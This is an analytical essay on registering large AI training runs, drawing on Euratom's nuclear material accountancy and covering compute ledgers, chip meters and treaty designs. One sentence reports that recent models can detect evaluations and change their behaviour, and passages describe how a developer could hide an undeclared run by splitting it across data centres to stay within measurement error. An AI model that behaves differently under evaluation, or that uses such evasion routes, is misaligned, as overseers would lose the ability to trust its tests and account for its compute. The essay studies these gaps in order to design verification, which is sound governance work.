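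From October 2023 to January 2025, an executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the order showed that a government can administer such reports, but adds that nobody has tested their accuracy against someone trying to cheat.

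Two proposals deal with checks between states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. Data centres would keep registries of what their chips had done, and international inspectors could visit and count the chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a computation threshold. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers above the threshold.

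Other proposals would have the owners of the computers do the reporting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would require cloud companies, which rent out chips, to tell the American export-control agency twice a year how much computation each customer had used. The scheme is national, but an international body could ask for the same report.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, comes closest to direct declaration. She looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. For the itemised list of nuclear material that a plant files after its yearly count, she suggests a "hardware inventory report", a confidential list of chips, servers and network equipment that developers or data-centre operators would send to a central body. She rates its feasibility as low because no body with the power to demand it exists. She is more hopeful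 about voluntary disclosure by developers, and most hopeful about a public database of news, research papers and chip shipments, which needs nobody's consent.

Some proposals would register chips rather than training runs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to track chips from the factory to the user so that governments could halt dangerous runs. Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* describes a Global Compute Registry that would record who owns and uses computing power. A registry of training runs lists who has declared a large run, and a chip registry would add who is able to carry one out. Material accountancy needs both kinds of entry, one for the stock and one for changes to it.

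Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, favours a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's, supported by chips that can prove what they have computed. ICT4Peace (2026) would keep binding global rules narrow, like the bank rules after the 2008 crisis, which applied only to banks whose failure would endanger the whole system.

Euratom seems to be missing from the literature that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. They discuss the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arms control treaties and the failed American plan of the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control, but Euratom is not among the precedents Hatz describes. Somebody may still have used it, since the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new AI institutions. The omission is odd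 because Euratom deals directly with companies, and in that respect it fits AI better than the IAEA does.

### What critics say about the nuclear comparison

Many people reject the comparison altogether. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object that policy should not be based on the analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology and too different from nuclear technology. Hatz also reports the objections that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies do most AI development, that AI advances faster than institutions can adapt, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

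The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is weaker against a registry than against regulating AI as a whole, because a registry would cover only the few companies that carry out the largest runs. A hospital that uses a chatbot would file nothing, just as a hospital that uses electricity from a reactor files nothing with Euratom. The role of private companies is a good objection to copying the IAEA, which has no authority over operators, but Euratom has supervised companies since it began.

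Copying is a harder problem. Hatz, citing earlier work on compute governance, notes that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. When Lingen shipped uranium to Richland by mistake, the uranium was no longer at Lingen, so the accounts could show a loss. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Copies can also be modified cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A registry of training runs would therefore record where a model came from, but not who has it now or what they have done to it. It could still give governments early notice of the most capable models, since developing a new one usually has to start with a large run.

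The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, doubts both simple analogies and simple rejections of them. She argues that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses ran, contrary to the common claim that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none. She also observes that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Euratom's history supports this observation, so the useful test is whether the conditions that led its members to accept direct declaration exist for AI.

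### A treaty and a court that bind companies

Inside the EU, an AI registry would already have legal authority like Euratom's, because the AI Act binds companies directly and the Commission can fine them. Nothing similar exists elsewhere. A treaty could oblige each state to pass a law requiring its developers to file with the international body, but only that state's prosecutors could act against a developer that failed to file. If the state chose not to investigate, or not to share what it found, the international body would have no legal recourse.

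A supporter of a registry could reply that Euratom's court played little visible part in enforcement. Sanctions were rare, and the Commission needs national authorities to carry them out. Governments could also enforce a registry by means other than a court, and Belfield suggests letting only companies that accept oversight build up large concentrations of advanced chips. Denying chips to the others would be the equivalent of withdrawing a plant's nuclear material.

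Penalties such as cutting off chips would work better against companies than against governments. Euratom never withdrew anyone's nuclear material, a penalty too drastic for most accounting faults. A registry that could only cut off chips would have the same trouble punishing a late form, so it would also need fines. But fining developers would not replace the Commission's power over governments, which it used in the case of the pond at Sellafield. That power matters for AI because a government may have asked for the runs that worry other countries most.

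### Chips as the new uranium

Euratom's members accepted inspection in exchange for American uranium. The consolidated Euratom treaty still lists a regular and equitable supply of fuel among the Community's tasks, immediately before preventing the diversion of nuclear material. A registry could similarly offer developers access to advanced chips in exchange for reporting their training runs. Belfield calculates that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods subject to nuclear export controls, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, which makes the chip supply even more concentrated.

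The bargain would work on countries that need to import chips, but not on the United States, which controls the exports. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI data cited by Gomes, so a registry that left out the United States would miss most of the large runs. The supplier in 1956 also accepted no conditions on its own plants, but that mattered less because Euratom's purpose was to monitor western Europe.

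China is a hard case for the opposite reason. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022 and would have to reverse that policy to make the bargain. China also has other options. Gomes points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that, despite these restrictions, released a model in January 2025 that it claimed rivalled the leading ones. American prosecutors have broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in about seven months.

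Euratom's history is encouraging because operators went on reporting after uranium became plentiful, so the bargain had to last only until the system was written into the treaty. Timing therefore matters a great deal for AI. Ansari warns that a few firms may dominate chip manufacturing for about as long as it takes to develop the measuring tools a treaty would need.

### Six allies, or two rivals

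The six founders of Euratom were allies of the United States and were negotiating a common market at the same time. The international network of AI safety institutes is a somewhat similar group. Belfield lists the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and the EU's AI Office among its members. These members could agree on a common form for declaring training runs without waiting for anyone else, and there would be little paperwork because five to ten companies carry out most of the largest runs.

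France wanted Euratom controls largely because it distrusted West Germany. The six founders still had a shared reason to accept an institution, and other things to trade for it. A registry among countries that are suspicious of each other is therefore possible in principle.

China could object that a registry run by American allies amounts to self-inspection, as the Soviet Union did about Euratom. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, studied the American plan of the 1940s, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An allied registry could start quickly, but it would have to be open to outside checks from the beginning if it was ever to include China.

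### A compute ledger

The last of Euratom's advantages is that inspectors can weigh uranium. An illustrative ledger shows what happens without that. Suppose an invented data centre has 20,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, and each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. No chip works at its peak all the time, because it waits for data from memory and from other chips. The share of peak speed that it achieves is its utilisation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the formula:

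computation = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the chips could do at most 15.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors estimate utilisation at 35 per cent, the chips did about 5.4 × 10^25. The developer's declared training runs total 5.0 × 10^25, which leaves 0.4 × 10^25 unexplained. The gap might come from experiments, from customers using finished models, or from an undeclared run.

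| Real utilisation | Computation done (10^25 FLOP) | Declared (10^25 FLOP) | Unexplained (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 35% | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

If utilisation was really 40 per cent, the total rises by 0.8 × 10^25, which brings the unexplained amount above the reporting threshold of 10^25. At 32 per cent the gap disappears. An error of a few percentage points in one estimate therefore determines whether the data centre's records balance or leave room for a secret run large enough to require reporting.

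The hypothetical fuel plant from the earlier sections measured its uranium to about one part in 3,000, whereas raising utilisation from 35 to 40 per cent increases a training run's compute total by one part in seven.

Better estimates would help, but the ledger also lacks the physical inventory that the plant's had. On 30 June the plant's staff could ignore the year's paperwork and weigh what was in the building. Computing operations leave nothing to weigh, and nobody can tell from the trained model how much computation went into it. Inspectors can only compare the developer's declaration with an estimate, and much of that estimate may also come from the developer.

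This also removes the advantage of keeping accounts for a long time, because a compute ledger has no closing stock to carry forward and cancel earlier errors. Over five quarters, the total error would be more than twice a single quarter's if the quarterly errors were independent, and five times as large if inspectors overestimated utilisation by the same amount every time.

### Counting hours instead of operations

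Chips and time can still be counted. The data centre's 20,000 chips can supply at most 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach in which a data centre accounts for enough of its chip-hours that too few remain for a violation. Inspectors check reactors in a similar way, by counting fuel assemblies rather than weighing powder.

If the chips ran at 35 per cent of their peak, the declared work took 39.7 million chip-hours, leaving 3.5 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would fit in the remaining hours only if the chips reached 79 per cent of their peak, more than twice the rate of the declared work. Inspectors could reasonably rule that out. But if the declared work ran at 40 per cent, it needed only 34.7 million chip-hours, and the other 8.5 million would be enough for a secret run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the same rate.

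The inspectors have to find out how fast the declared work ran. They could time a repeat of a small part of it on similar chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such partial re-runs among its methods, along with power meters that give a separate estimate of how hard the chips worked. The repeat needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's code, and Scher and Thiergart say that would be hard to arrange.

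If the estimate of utilisation had a standard error of two percentage points, or about 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a secret run of 10^25 FLOP in this data centre would stand out at more than three standard errors. A developer could hide the run better by spreading it over ten data centres of the same size, with only 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP in each. Even if inspectors added up all ten ledgers, the combined error would be about as large as the secret run, and a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in six. Rahman's paper suggests that this is a practical concern, because new training methods make it easier to spread a large run across scattered hardware.

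### What the chips themselves could record

A meter on each chip would replace the estimate of utilisation with a count of operations. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and software on the machine can access them. These counters would be good enough for a cooperative company but weak against a determined cheat. Dedicated security circuits could take up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the circuits would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them.

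*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a secure processor beside each AI chip to attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. Adding up the receipts back to the model's random starting point would give the total computation used for that model. This would link operations to a product, roughly as batch records do for uranium.

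With receipts, the registry would also have to decide which computation to count. If a run crashes halfway and the developer restarts it from an earlier saved copy, the chips repeat some of the work. Counting the repeated work might put the total over the threshold when it would otherwise be under. Euratom needed pages of codes for questions like this, such as whether a weight of nuclear material was measured or estimated.

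Meters improve the registry's entries for known chips but don't help find unknown ones. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses and making sure there are no undeclared ones. The IAEA learned from Iraq to make the same distinction, between a correct declaration and a complete one. Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical methods until much more research is done. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could be used much sooner, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

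The strongest reply to these doubts is that a registry could be useful even if its accounts were poor. A cloud company and its customer would each report the same work, so inspectors could compare the two figures as Euratom compares a shipper's weight with the receiver's. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also proposes checking each cloud company's totals against the hours it billed. A company would then need an accomplice to make a false declaration. These checks would help least with the largest developers that own their data centres, since they would write both reports.

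Measuring computation also has one advantage over testing the model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it, which does not affect a power meter. However, Baker and colleagues leave open which technical limits would reduce the risks.

### Three ways to file

A registry could receive its declarations by one of three routes.

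| Design | Who could compel a late filer | Closest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers file with a world body | The developer's own state, unless a treaty created new powers | None |
| Developers file with a regional body, which relays the reports | The regional body and its court | Euratom and the IAEA |
| States collect the figures and file | The state, under its own law | The IAEA's agreements with most countries |

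If developers filed directly with a world body, it would receive their own figures, which no government had combined or edited. This design has no nuclear precedent. The European Commission can enforce Euratom's reporting rules in court, but the IAEA has no such power over companies. Even the Commission learned of some AI incidents from the press, and a world body without any powers would probably do worse.

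A registry covering the United States and China would require each government to let its companies report to an organisation that employed the other's nationals. German industry's old fear of espionage would return with better reason, because a notice sent two weeks before a run would reveal a developer's plans to competitors. Part of Euratom's solution for sensitive drawings could carry over. A developer could file only the dates and the total, and keep the logs on site for inspectors. This would protect the code but still reveal the plans, so the two governments might accept declarations only after a run had ended. The registry would then record past runs but could not give warning of new ones.

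**Developers file with a regional body.** This is the Euratom pattern, and the EU could adopt it most easily because its AI Office already receives the notices. The EU would have to authorize the office to pass them on. Because the AI Act also applies to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, Brussels could relay some information about both countries' models without an agreement between them. This arrangement would cover only models on the European market, and developers would report the figures themselves.

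No other region has an institution with Euratom's powers. If the United States and its allies created one, China would object, as the Soviet Union did to Euratom, that allies were inspecting themselves. The 1973 agreement resolved the Soviet objection by having the IAEA take independent measurements, which depended on scales, seals and samples that both sides accepted. Engineers have not finished developing the equivalent instruments for AI.

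A registry in which states file the reports is the most likely design for the United States and China. Neither would have to accept a foreign authority over its companies, and each would have a reason to file because it would want to see the other's figures. Companies would report to their own governments, as American developers did under the executive order, and the United States would need a new law or order to restore that requirement.

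The familiar weakness of a registry of state declarations is that each state writes the account others use to check it. Without inspectors taking measurements in data centres, as the IAEA's do in nuclear plants, two governments could not rely on each other's declarations. The registry could still show that both were willing to make a claim, and a false claim might embarrass one of them later.

The nuclear precedent is also weakest for these two countries. Both are nuclear-weapon states, which need not accept IAEA safeguards. Verification between them would be more like Cold War arms control, which several works in Hatz's review study for this reason. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers found that limiting the spread of weapons served both their interests, and that the major powers have not yet reached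 a similar understanding about AI.

Both governments would almost certainly exempt military runs, as France exempts its defence material. In France, the Commission can account for civil uranium until it moves to military use. A civil model could be copied for military use while the original stayed on sale, with no change in any ledger. The registry would therefore need a separate duty to declare such transfers, which neither government would easily accept.
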